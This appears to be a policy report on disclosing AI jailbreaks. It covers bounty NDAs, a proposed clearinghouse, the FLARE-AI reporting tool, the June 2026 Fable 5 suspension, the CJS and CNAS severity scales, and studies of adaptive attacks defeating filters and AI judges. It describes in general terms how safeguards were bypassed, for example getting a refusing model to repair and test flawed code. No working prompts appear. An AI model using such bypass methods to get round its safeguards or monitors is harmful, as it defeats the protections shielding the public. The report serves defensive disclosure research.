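This rule fits the theory of disclosure fairly well, because it reserves advance notice for dangerous flaws that a company can fix. It is harder to apply to universal jailbreaks that exploit a flaw no company knows how to fix. Transluce lists universal jailbreaks as an example of a security vulnerability but also requires a feasible fix, so an evaluator would have to decide which part of the definition takes priority.

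Companies may also do little when authors warn them before publishing. Piao and colleagues describe how Boucher and Anderson found that invisible changes to a text could disrupt commercial language software and reported the attack to a range of suppliers. The two researchers received little response, and most of the model providers left the flaw in place at the time. The attack was not a jailbreak, but authors who report jailbreaks could face the same problem. Requiring notice before publication protects the public only if companies act on it, and requiring authors to wait for a fix could let an unresponsive company block publication.

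An evaluator that depends on companies for access to unreleased models has good reasons to follow AEF-1. Academics follow it only if they choose to or if a funder, university or publisher asks them to.

### Contracts, criteria and a clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose four changes that companies could make immediately:

- Limit NDAs to harmful answers and complete prompts. Finders could publish a general account after a fix or an agreed delay, and could tell governments and other affected companies sooner.
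- Publish the criteria for a serious jailbreak in enough detail for an expert in the subject to apply them. A finder who disagreed with a grade could appeal to an independent expert, and a company could overrule the expert only with approval from its leadership.
- Accept reports all year and for many kinds of harm, rather than for a month or two on a narrow subject.
- Share jailbreaks and defences with other companies regularly, and reveal how often this happens.

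The limited NDA would remove the strongest objection to bounties without releasing a prompt that a novice could paste into a model. It would still carry some risk, because AI agents have rebuilt published attacks from a paper's text alone. A general account might therefore have to leave out key parts of the method as well as the prompt, and a company and a finder could easily disagree about how much to omit.

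Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed a common rating system in November. The Forum has also arranged an agreement under which members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, can share information about flaws, but outsiders do not know how much members use it.

In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse modelled on the CERT Coordination Center. It would take reports from anyone whose identity it could verify and grade them on a common scale with help from outside specialists. It would then notify all affected companies and the relevant government bodies at the same time and start an embargo. When the embargo ended, it would help the finder publish and receive credit, and pay a bounty from a fund supported by the companies. It would also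 then release statistics on how common and serious jailbreaks are and how long each company takes to fix them. Longpre and Appel had proposed a similar Disclosure Coordination Center in 2025.

The strongest argument for a clearinghouse is that no single company would control the report. One submission would reach every affected developer, and a company that rated a jailbreak trivial could not keep it from the others. Clearinghouse staff would also know whom to contact, which even a well-connected tester like Gleave sometimes has to find out through personal acquaintances.

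A clearinghouse would also hold a collection of working jailbreaks, making it an attractive target for thieves. It would have to set an embargo for companies that work at different speeds, a problem that Cavusoglu and colleagues could not solve for software with their model. It would also need companies to cooperate, even though publishing their repair times might embarrass them. Experts have similar doubts about Gold Eagle, a larger US government programme. Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reports that they consider the government's promises overblown, though they think the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. Gold Eagle deals with software flaws, which coordinators have handled for decades, and nobody yet has that much experience with jailbreaks.

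### How a report travels through FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool, is the part of this system closest to working. Before designing it, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues surveyed 12 existing reporting systems run by AI companies, government bodies and public databases. Only three allowed anonymous reports. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and anyone warning several organisations had to enter similar information repeatedly. Many AI researchers did not know the companies' channels existed. Longpre and colleagues also found little evidence that developers share the reports they receive with competitors, even when the same flaw could affect both companies.

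Suppose someone finds a jailbreak that works on models from two companies. With FLARE-AI, the report would travel as follows.

1. The finder answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the last question stops the submission and brings up advice on where to report, because possessing or sending such material may be illegal.
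2. The tool uses the other two answers to choose the remaining questions. If the jailbreak has caused no known harm but could help a criminal, the finder sees questions about how an attacker might use it.
3. The finder names both models and describes the flaw. Only six fields are compulsory, but the finder can fill in up to 30, including the steps to reproduce the jailbreak and any plans to publish it.
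4. The tool produces a report in a standard format that other organisations' software can read. The finder can download it and stop there, in which case the tool keeps no copy.
5. If the finder wants to send the report, the tool suggests recipients based on the models and type of flaw. The finder might choose both companies and the CERT Coordination Center, which can arrange a joint response.
6. The tool delivers the report by email or directly into the recipients' systems. Developers receive the full technical details, while public incident databases receive only information suitable for publication.

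This saves finders from searching for the right address and removes most of the repeated paperwork, but the recipients still decide what to do with the report. A company can ignore it, dispute its severity or take months to fix the flaw, and a finder who has signed an NDA may not be free to submit a report at all. Sending a working jailbreak to more organisations also creates more opportunities for a leak, so a finder might reasonably describe the weakness first and send the complete prompt only to developers who reply.

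Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Several organisations have committed to connect their systems to the reporting tool. In early trials, security researchers used prototypes to report real flaws they had already found, and their comments led to changes in the wording and options that helped make the tool easier to use. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster responses.

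FLARE-AI cannot supply all of that evidence, because it does not store reports centrally. The organisations that receive them would have to record when each report arrived, when a fix took effect and whether variations of the jailbreak still worked. Those records could show whether a clearinghouse speeds up fixes. Finding out whether faster fixes reduce misuse would also require the companies' logs of attempts to use the reported jailbreaks before and after each fix.

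## The Fable 5 suspension, a withheld jailbreak and the new severity scales

Companies rarely reveal when they received a jailbreak report or how long they took to act on it. A case from June 2026 is a partial exception, because the report led the US government to force Anthropic's newest models offline, and journalists reconstructed the events almost hour by hour. The two sides never agreed on how serious the jailbreak was. Their dispute made proposals for grading jailbreaks more urgent, and it may have influenced a well-known jailbreaker's decision in July to announce a universal jailbreak without publishing it.

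### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9. It shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to a few trusted partners because it was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards and was open to everyone. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, a source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and the government had not objected.

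On Thursday night, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report that described its researchers getting past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. It is unclear whether Amazon told Anthropic first, as coordinated disclosure would require.

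Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. Anthropic received the Commerce Department's order at 5:21 p.m. The order barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using either model. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., roughly a day after Amazon's call.

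On June 26 the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Researchers from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

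Anthropic therefore needed at most 18 days after the order to produce a fix, close to the 20 days in the exposure model's main example. However, few companies will work under that much pressure. The 99% figure also covers only the technique in Amazon's report, and Anthropic gives no figure for variations of it.

### Whether it was a jailbreak at all

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic concluded that the technique was a minor jailbreak that had reached only into its safety margin. On the day of the order, it argued that recalling every model with a narrow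 jailbreak would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty and helped write the international standards for disclosing software flaws, went further and denied that the paper showed a bypass. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with known flaws and new code with planted ones. The model refused to review the code for security problems but repaired it when asked. The researchers turned its answers into test scripts through several manual steps. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work, because defenders need a model that can repair code and test the repair.

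Anthropic had given Moussouris the paper, and she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it, so other specialists could not check her interpretation. According to an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026), she said Anthropic was not paying her.

White House adviser David Sacks gave a different account, saying that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused officials' request to fix it or withdraw the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic was "overly confident" and had dismissed the finding as isolated. Nolan also relays a Semafor report that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what evidence they had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

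Part of the disagreement comes from the two uses of a proof of concept, a short program that shows a flaw is real. A defender can run one to check that a repair worked, and an attacker can use it as the start of an exploit. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that, according to people familiar with Amazon's concerns, these centred on Fable 5's willingness to write such programs. Anthropic's own rules for Fable 5, published after the model's return, put exploit development in a high-risk category that the classifiers should block. The one demonstration therefore fell into that category by type of task, although the uplift it gave was trivial.

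Officials also seem to have worried about what the technique might make possible next. One told Axios that other companies' models were not a comparable threat because they fell short of Mythos. Anthropic's tests show that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, but known and planted flaws are a poor test of the most a model can do. Testing whether the technique would unlock Fable 5's rarer abilities would require trying it on flaws that weaker models cannot find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities, but no known public test has used targets that hard.

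Moussouris also claimed that nobody could fix the behaviour without weakening the model for defence, and the new classifier partly tests this. Anthropic blocked the reported technique, but it says the classifier now stops harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris was right that a fix would make the model less useful to defenders. Without a figure for the extra false alarms, it is hard to say whether the fix was worth it.

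### How a private report reached the public

Amazon took its report to the government, and nobody published it. No paper feed, AI-made podcast or code release is known to have spread the technique, so the episode is mainly a test of private disclosure and provides little evidence about aggregation.

A general description of the technique still became public. Moussouris described it in her post on June 15, four days after Amazon's call, and Willison's widely read programming blog carried The Atlantic's account of it a day later. She also discussed the report on a security podcast, *Three Buddy Problem*, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*. Anthropic announced its fix about two weeks after her post. If Fable 5 had stayed online, anyone who read those descriptions could have tried the technique in the meantime, though they would still have had to work out the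 manual steps.

Moussouris had little reason to keep the technique secret because she believed it was a legitimate use of the model. An embargo therefore depends on people agreeing about how severe a finding is, as well as being willing to keep it secret. Someone who thinks a finding is harmless may describe it publicly while the company is still deciding what to do.

### How Anthropic's draft scale works

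Software companies grade flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a number from 0 to 10. AI companies had no equivalent for jailbreaks in June. Working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking. It has four axes:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. Unreliable output lowers the score, because the attacker then has to know which answers are right.
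- Breadth: how many targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single software flaw scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill with AI models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack, once the attacker knows it.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public technique gets the full score, as does one so easy to find that it might as well be public. A technique gets 0 if finding it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential.

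The grader adds the four scores and converts the total into a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with low, medium and high in between. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is 0, the grader stops there and the jailbreak is level 0, however broad, easy or famous it is.

Graders can raise the calculated level but cannot lower it. Anthropic suggests raising it when no fix is likely soon, when combining the jailbreak with others makes it worse, or when a single output is dangerous enough by itself.

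In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, the same jailbreak can receive different grades at different times. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw in December 2021, the capability gain would have been large. A technique that found only Log4Shell would score 0 for breadth, which would limit the total. But a grader could then raise the level, because one of Anthropic's examples of a dangerous single output is a new, critical flaw in widely used software. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the capability gain and the level are both 0.

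If Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is right, that jailbreak would also score at or near the bottom, because weaker models could do the same work. Anthropic's main argument in June has become the first step of its scale, which is convenient for the company, but the step is sensible because a jailbreak that adds nothing to freely available tools does little harm. The scale would not have ended the June dispute, though, because a grader who suspected that the technique could do more than Amazon had shown would have scored it higher.

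### How summaries and code raise the score

Scores on the last two axes can rise even if the jailbreak and the model don't change. The table illustrates this with invented scores for one technique at three stages. Capability gain has a maximum of 4, and the example assumes that the other axes do too, and that totals of 1–4, 5–8, 9–12 and 13–16 correspond to levels 1 to 4.

| What people have done with the technique | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease of weaponization | Discoverability | Total | Level |
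|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trusted reporter keeps it confidential | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 2 (medium) |
| Somebody posts a summary with enough detail to use | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 3 (high) |
| Somebody also releases code that runs it | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 13 | 4 (critical) |

Different cut-offs would give different levels, but the total could only rise. If each level is three times as serious as the one below it, the technique is nine times as serious at the third stage as at the first.

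The summary has this effect only if it is the first public description that a reader could use. If the paper is already online, discoverability is at its maximum and doesn't rise when a popular feed brings the paper thousands more readers. The scale therefore captures first publication much better than aggregation. It also handles packaging better than aggregation, because a public technique can still be hard to use until somebody releases code. But the gap between a public technique and usable code is shrinking, because AI agents can now rebuild some published attacks from the text in about half an hour.

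A low discoverability score could also slow the fix. Anthropic plans to match its response to the severity level, so it may respond more slowly to a confidential report than it would if the same jailbreak were public. In the exposure model, an embargo does worse than immediate publication when the company doesn't use the time to work on a fix. A finder who learns that publicity raises the severity level also has a reason to publish. One remedy would be to also score how severe each confidential jailbreak would be if it leaked, and to set the deadline for the fix by that second score. In the example, a leak alone would raise the total from 6 to 10, so the company would treat the confidential technique as high severity from the start.

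The draft is also ambiguous about how to score easily found jailbreaks that a trusted reporter is keeping secret. One rule gives them the full score for discoverability and another gives them 0. Such cases are not rare, since government testers have found several jailbreaks within hours. The full score seems more sensible, because the reporter's silence does not stop others from finding the same jailbreak.

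### The CNAS proposal

CNAS published its own four axes for rating jailbreak severity on June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline. Universality is close to Anthropic's breadth, and "unlocks" (how dangerous the released content is) is close to capability gain. Depth, which has no counterpart in Anthropic's draft, records whether a jailbreak works in a single exchange, a longer conversation, or a long task that the model carries out by itself. Depth matters a good deal for hacking, since a real break-in usually takes many steps.

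The fourth axis, diffusion, concerns how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak. It has four stages:

1. A single sophisticated team has it.
2. Moderately capable groups share methods with each other.
3. Somebody publishes the technique openly.
4. Somebody publishes the prompt openly.

The second stage fits the Discord group that Shen and colleagues found in 2023, whose members asked each other not to post their jailbreak in public. Anthropic's draft describes only the two ends of its discoverability axis, so a grader would have to decide where such a group belongs. The step from the third stage to the fourth matters most to low-skill users. CNAS puts this step on the same axis as the spread of the technique, whereas Anthropic would record it under ease of weaponization. A published prompt's rating does not rise on either scale when it moves from an obscure page to a popular feed.

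CNAS does not add its axes together, and its main concern is who does the grading. It wants CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) to receive reports, reproduce each attack and its variations, and test them on other companies' models. The government would then choose a response proportionate to the risk, ranging from a patch to identity checks for users to cutting off public access. This process might have provided the test that was missing in June, when officials and Anthropic argued about a report that few others had read.

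The same agencies would authorise public disclosure, and CNAS does not explain what would happen to a researcher who published without permission. Universities and companies would probably comply, but an anonymous hobbyist might publish anyway or stop reporting.

### Objections to scoring jailbreaks

Resilient Cyber supports a common scale but doubts that AI companies should own it, much as Barton-Cooper and Gleave object to companies grading the reports in their own bounty programmes. Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent owner such as the security non-profit OWASP, which is developing a broader scoring system for AI flaws. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project, as are representatives of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the NSA.

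The government is also an awkward arbiter, because it was a party to the dispute in June and the NSA has its own uses for ways into computer systems. A panel of outside experts would avoid both conflicts of interest, but its members would need the working jailbreak, and each additional person who has it could leak it.

The record of CVSS suggests that even a trusted severity score can mislead. Resilient Cyber cites research that found that choosing which software flaws to fix by severity alone worked no better than choosing at random, because most flaws rated severe are never attacked. US federal agencies have since moved to a method that also considers whether anyone is exploiting the flaw. Anthropic's draft axes don't consider whether anyone is exploiting a jailbreak. They also leave out where the model is running, although a jailbroken customer service chatbot is much less dangerous than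 a jailbroken agent that controls a company's live systems.

Publishing a score could also draw attackers to the flaw. Bostrom would call this an attention hazard, since attackers who see a "critical" rating next to a model's name learn that the flaw is worth looking for, even if the rating reveals nothing else. The Commerce Department's order probably had this effect, because it revealed that the government thought Fable 5 had a serious weakness. Companies and governments could avoid most of the problem by sharing scores privately and publishing them only after a fix. But they then couldn't publish a low score before the fix, when it might reassure people, as Anthropic would surely have liked to do in June.

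Competing scales could force companies, regulators and researchers to convert grades from one scale to another. The Frontier Model Forum's November proposal may help. Ferreira says it grades jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which resemble three of Anthropic's four axes.

These are reasons to improve the scales, but treating all jailbreaks alike is worse. Resilient Cyber reports that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, has proved that no finite set of safeguards can stop every adversarial prompt. If every model can be jailbroken, a government that treats the existence of a jailbreak as sufficient grounds for suspension could suspend any model.

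### The jailbreak that Pliny withheld

On July 24, 2026, the jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator announced a universal jailbreak but withheld it for a disclosure period, citing the political climate. Pliny doubted that publishing it would add any danger. Fable 5 had been back online for just over three weeks, so Pliny was probably thinking partly of the suspension. A public universal jailbreak could have given the government a stronger reason to act than Amazon's narrow jailbreak had.

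As of early December 2026, no outside tester is known to have confirmed the jailbreak, and nobody is known to have released it publicly. The closest independent evidence is *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 29, 2026), from the testing organisation FAR.AI. It reported how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were not reliably jailbroken.

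FAR.AI's testers did not have Pliny's technique, so their results neither confirm nor refute the claim, but they do suggest how much it would matter if true. A universal jailbreak for a model that anyone can break for $300 would be unremarkable, and Pliny could well be right that publishing it would do little harm. One for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would be rare, and publishing the prompt would save low-skill users a search they could hardly complete themselves. Pliny's doubt about the harm would then be much harder to defend.

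If the jailbreak is real, the case counts against the assumption that only academics and companies will observe an embargo. A hobbyist with a large audience chose to wait, although he apparently did so for political reasons and doubted that waiting would improve safety. People who wait for political reasons may stop when the politics change. Political pressure could also make people less willing to report jailbreaks. Nolan quotes Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, who warned that the June order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government. A researcher who has seen one private report lead to all users losing access to a model might hesitate to send another.

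The two cases show that a company can block a reported technique in under three weeks and that a private report can become public in four days, but they are too few to show how often such things happen. They provide no evidence on whether secrecy prevented misuse, because nobody has published counts of attempts to use either jailbreak, and there is no similar case in which the finder published immediately. No paper feed or code release played a part in the known events.

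Finders could make a withheld jailbreak easier to check. On the day of the announcement, Pliny could have published a cryptographic hash of the prompt, a short string that anyone can compute from the full text but that does not reveal it. When the prompt came out later, readers could compute the hash again and confirm that the text had existed in July. The hash would not prove that the prompt had worked, so the finder would also need to show it privately to a tester such as AISI, which could announce whether it worked, on which models and for how many types of request, without releasing the prompt.

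## Evidence on what open attack research contributes to defence

As long as Pliny's jailbreak stays secret, other researchers can't check it or test their own defences against it. Supporters of open publication claim that published attacks expose defences that do not work, that defenders can turn known attacks into protection, that outside scrutiny makes companies act, and that restrictions deter people from doing the research. There is good evidence for the first two claims and little for the others. Even if a claim is true, it may only justify publishing something less than a working attack.

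### Defences that failed a second test

Developers of a new defence usually test it themselves and report how few attacks got through. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 such defences. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates close to zero, but in the new tests the rate was above 90% for most of the defences.

| Type of defence | Defences tested | Attack success rate in the new tests |
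|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | 3 | Above 95% for all three |
| Training on examples of attacks | 3 | 96–100% |
| Separate filters | 4 | Above 90% for three, 71% for the fourth |
| Checks hidden from the attacker | 2 | 95% for one; the other failed in every case |

Nasr and colleagues adapted each attack to the defence it targeted and allowed themselves plenty of computing power. They used automated search and ran an online contest with more than 500 participants. In a selected set of scenarios, one automated method succeeded 69% of the time, while the contestants together succeeded in every scenario.

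Most of these tests concerned prompt injection, but the two defences aimed mainly at jailbreaks did no better, with attack success rates of 98% and 100%.

The original results were misleading partly because the developers had relied on published attacks. Many had used a fixed list of old prompts, or general-purpose attack programs that nobody had adapted to the defence. A defence can learn to block everything on such a list without becoming much safer. Nasr and colleagues benefited from a different kind of openness, because they could read how the defences worked and build on published attack methods. They found that they didn't need to invent a fundamentally new method.

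Attacks on one of the hidden checks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the check, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew the paper and the code. These results suggest that publishing the design helped attackers, but that secrecy would have stopped only about a quarter of the attacks.

Fixed lists are still useful for comparing many models on the same test. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that models gave unsafe answers to 11.08% of prompts without a jailbreak and 18.65% with one. Three models (Gemma 4 31B Instruct, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Given the failures that Nasr and colleagues found, this does not prove that the three can withstand an attacker who adapts.

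Nasr and colleagues include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who could have shared the results privately. But everyone else who had read the original claims would then have gone on believing them. Other researchers also need to know the method to judge whether a correction is right, though it is less clear that they need the full text of every successful attack. Nasr and colleagues published both their findings and their methods, arguing that without capable public tests, people would keep building defences that only appear to work.

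### Turning known attacks into protection

Defenders can use successful attacks to build new defences. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether a company could block a class of jailbreaks after seeing a single example. They gave the defender one successful prompt from each of six types of attack. A language model then wrote about 1,000 imitations for each type, and the defender used them to retrain the filter that screens users' requests.

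Retraining the filter cut attack success rates by 99.6% on average for attacks of the same types, and by 93.6% for altered versions that it had not seen. Much of the improvement came from the imitations, since 12% of attacks still succeeded after retraining without them, compared with about 1.3% after retraining with all of them. The retrained filter blocked only slightly more harmless requests than before.

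This supports Barton-Cooper and Gleave's reply to Google that fixes need not take years. However, Peng and colleagues chose the altered versions in advance, so the test did not include an attacker who studied the new filter and looked for a way round it. In later tests by Nasr and colleagues, the defences that had learned from known attacks failed against that kind of attacker. Peng and colleagues also warn that a quick response is not enough when a single answer could cause great harm.

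Filters also go out of date. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on one month of jailbreaks from early 2023 and did not update it. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. They retrained a second detector every week on the past week's prompts, using the detector's own classifications as labels. When both detectors wrongly flagged one harmless request in a thousand, the retrained one missed 0.3% of jailbreaks over the whole period and the fixed one missed about 4%.

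These figures are probably too favourable. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks in the data came from just 76 templates on one website, which Piet and colleagues sampled according to users' votes. They also treated each template as new on the day its votes peaked, so the study cannot measure earlier misuse. The weekly detector caught only 10% and 14% of the successful attacks of two automated types missing from its training data. A separate monitor, which tested whether a suspicious prompt also unlocked other forbidden requests, caught 51% and 79%.

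By 2026 at least one company was updating its filter in this way for paying customers. Sangfor, a Chinese security company, sells a small model that screens the inputs and outputs of its customers' chatbots. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at Sangfor, report in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* that 15 new threats required updates between April and June. An automated system handled 14 of them. Staff took over the other, an attack that used a language with little training data, after the system failed on it twice.

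For the six threats that Ming and colleagues describe in detail, an update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time. Doing the same work by hand took 40 to 90 hours. Neither figure includes the time before staff noticed the threat or the review before release. To learn about new jailbreaks, the staff depend on both private sources (customers and internal exercises) and public ones (recent papers and security forums).

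Ming and colleagues also tested the filter on three published attacks, which they rebuilt from academic papers and had not used to train it. The filter's score on these attacks rose from between 71 and 82 before the updates to between 92 and 97 after them. The score has a maximum of 100 and accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms.

If AI companies could update their filters this quickly, embargoes could be much shorter. The exposure model's main example allows 20 days for a fix, but a company that needed only one day could manage with two days' notice. If rediscovery took 200 days on average, expected exposure during those two days would be about 0.01 days, or roughly a quarter of an hour. Immediate publication would result in no exposure if the diffusion lag were two days, but only if the company noticed the attack on the first day.

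### An aggregator for defenders

Machine-written summaries can help defenders too. In *GuardrailAgent*, Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) built a system that searches for new jailbreak papers, has a language model summarise the strategy in each one, and compares users' prompts with the summaries and with about 2,400 jailbreak prompts from public collections.

With 30 papers in its library, the system caught 93.9% of the attack prompts aimed at one test model, while the best existing filter tested caught 72.0%. The system caught 88.5% of the prompts that had drawn harmful answers from that model. The three target models were old and weakly protected, and the library included papers describing several of the attacks in the test. The results therefore show that the system recognises known attacks well, but they are weaker evidence of how well it would catch new ones.

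Chang and colleagues also tested the summaries and the collected prompts separately on nine types of attack. The summaries alone were enough for good detection of most types, but the actual prompts worked better for two types whose wording varies widely. A description too general for a low-skill user to turn into an attack can therefore still help a defender, which strengthens the case for publishing a general description and withholding the prompt. That case is weaker where an AI agent could rebuild the attack from the description.

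Training a filter on known attacks has drawbacks. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) points out that full retraining is expensive, while small updates can make a filter worse at recognising older threats. Ming and colleagues avoid the second problem by retraining from scratch on all their accumulated data, which is feasible because their model is small. *Rapid Poison* (2026) shows that malicious submissions can cause severe failures in a filter that learns from reported jailbreaks. A company or clearinghouse that accepts reports from anyone therefore has to check them before training on them.

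Defenders can also generate their own attacks. The filter in *DARWIN* (2026) is trained on jailbreaks from a program that keeps generating new ones. It caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe content across nine benchmarks, more than any other filter in the comparison. But benchmarks are fixed lists, so this result is open to the same doubt as the original claims for the 12 defences. If attack-generating programs keep improving, companies may depend less on outsiders for examples, though the programs' designers still draw on published research.

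### Whether publication makes companies act

The evidence that outside scrutiny disciplines companies consists mostly of changes that followed a publication but may have had other causes. Piao and colleagues found that companies revised their reporting policies after academics published new kinds of attack. OpenAI's November 2023 update blocked most uses of the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues had collected, but the company may have been responding to its own logs.

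The best-documented quick fix is Anthropic's in June 2026, which followed a private report and a government order. Outside pressure can therefore work without anyone publishing the attack. But most people who find an attack cannot count on a government to intervene, and threatening to publish may be the only pressure they can apply.

Published tests can at least give customers a reason to doubt a vendor's claims. Nasr and colleagues defeated four filters more than 70% of the time, including Google's commercial product Model Armor, against which their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. Several of these researchers work for Google DeepMind. No known study has checked whether the developers of the 12 defences repaired them or corrected their claims.

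Some forms of public pressure don't require attack details. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, grades AI companies on their safety practices. In its summer 2026 index, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each got a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−. A poor grade may embarrass a company as much as a published jailbreak would, without giving anyone a prompt to copy. But graders need evidence, some of which has to come from people who test the models.

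### Researchers who held back

The most detailed account of how research has been deterred is *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024). Its 23 authors include people who had found and published jailbreaks. It reports that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. A suspension can also halt a researcher's other projects, many of which need access to the same models.

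They say researchers adapt to this risk in several ways. Some wait for others to go first and then copy whatever the companies tolerated. Some share their findings only with close contacts, so fewer people can check them. Others choose tamer subjects than they would otherwise study. They also argue that companies' access programmes are a poor substitute, because people with connections get in more easily and other applicants may never receive an answer.

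*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) reports that AI developers have targeted researchers over their work and told some to redact their findings. It adds that software companies were once just as hostile, and that these conflicts eventually led to today's disclosure processes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a forum user who was interested in OpenAI's biology bounty but felt that signing an NDA in this area was "a lot to ask".

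None of this shows how much research is missing. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* bases its observations on informal discussions among its authors and their colleagues, who were campaigning for legal protection. People who drop a project rarely leave a record of it, and no known survey has asked a representative group of researchers what they gave up and why.

The accounts also concern account bans, legal threats and secrecy agreements, which are much harsher than a short embargo. A 30-day publication delay might deter very few people, particularly if it came with a safe harbour. But a delay with no fixed end, or one that the affected company could extend at will, would raise the same fears as a secrecy agreement.

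### The case against more jailbreak papers

In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, a 2025 conference blog post, Rando complains that there is too much jailbreak research and that most of it looks the same. Rando compares it to computer vision researchers competing for slightly better scores on ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures. In a typical paper, a variation on a known method raises the success rate by a few percentage points on models already known to be vulnerable. Researchers who test defences often ignore these improvements and keep using an original attack from 2023.

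Rando thinks a jailbreak paper belongs at a leading conference if it reveals a weakness in a system that its developers claim is robust, or explores a new kind of model or use. A paper that only defeats a patch by slightly changing the old attack does not qualify, because researchers already know that patches don't fix the underlying weakness.

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) reported evidence for part of this criticism in *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment*. They ranked ten types of attack by how often each succeeded against an undefended model, and again by how much safer the model became when they gave it examples of that type to learn from. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.215, where 1 would be a perfect match. The most successful type ranked seventh for usefulness, and a type that never succeeded ranked second. Ten types and one older model are too few to rule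 out a stronger link, but a high success rate is not enough to show that an attack paper helps defenders.

Success rates can mislead in other ways. Nasr and colleagues found that attacks could fool both the model and the AI judge that scores its answers, so they checked their own successes by hand. Jailbreaking a model may also make its answers worse, as Cunningham and colleagues found for two attacks on Claude Opus 4.

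Public collections of jailbreaks also contain a lot of irrelevant material. Piet and colleagues checked 2,674 prompts labelled "jailbreak" in a collection that Shen and colleagues had published, and found that only about 900 were universal jailbreaks. Many of the others were long role-playing scenarios for getting explicit stories out of a model. Shen and colleagues had not designed the collection for training detectors, but a developer who used it for that purpose without checking it would train a filter largely on prompts that were not universal jailbreaks.

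After the post circulated, Rando added some objections from colleagues. One was that even minor papers draw people into the field and build up knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely agrees, but thinks those people would learn more from other problems. Another was that defences are improving. Rando accepts this, but attributes most of the progress to closed systems with many components, which make it harder for outsiders to tell whether anyone has solved the underlying problem.

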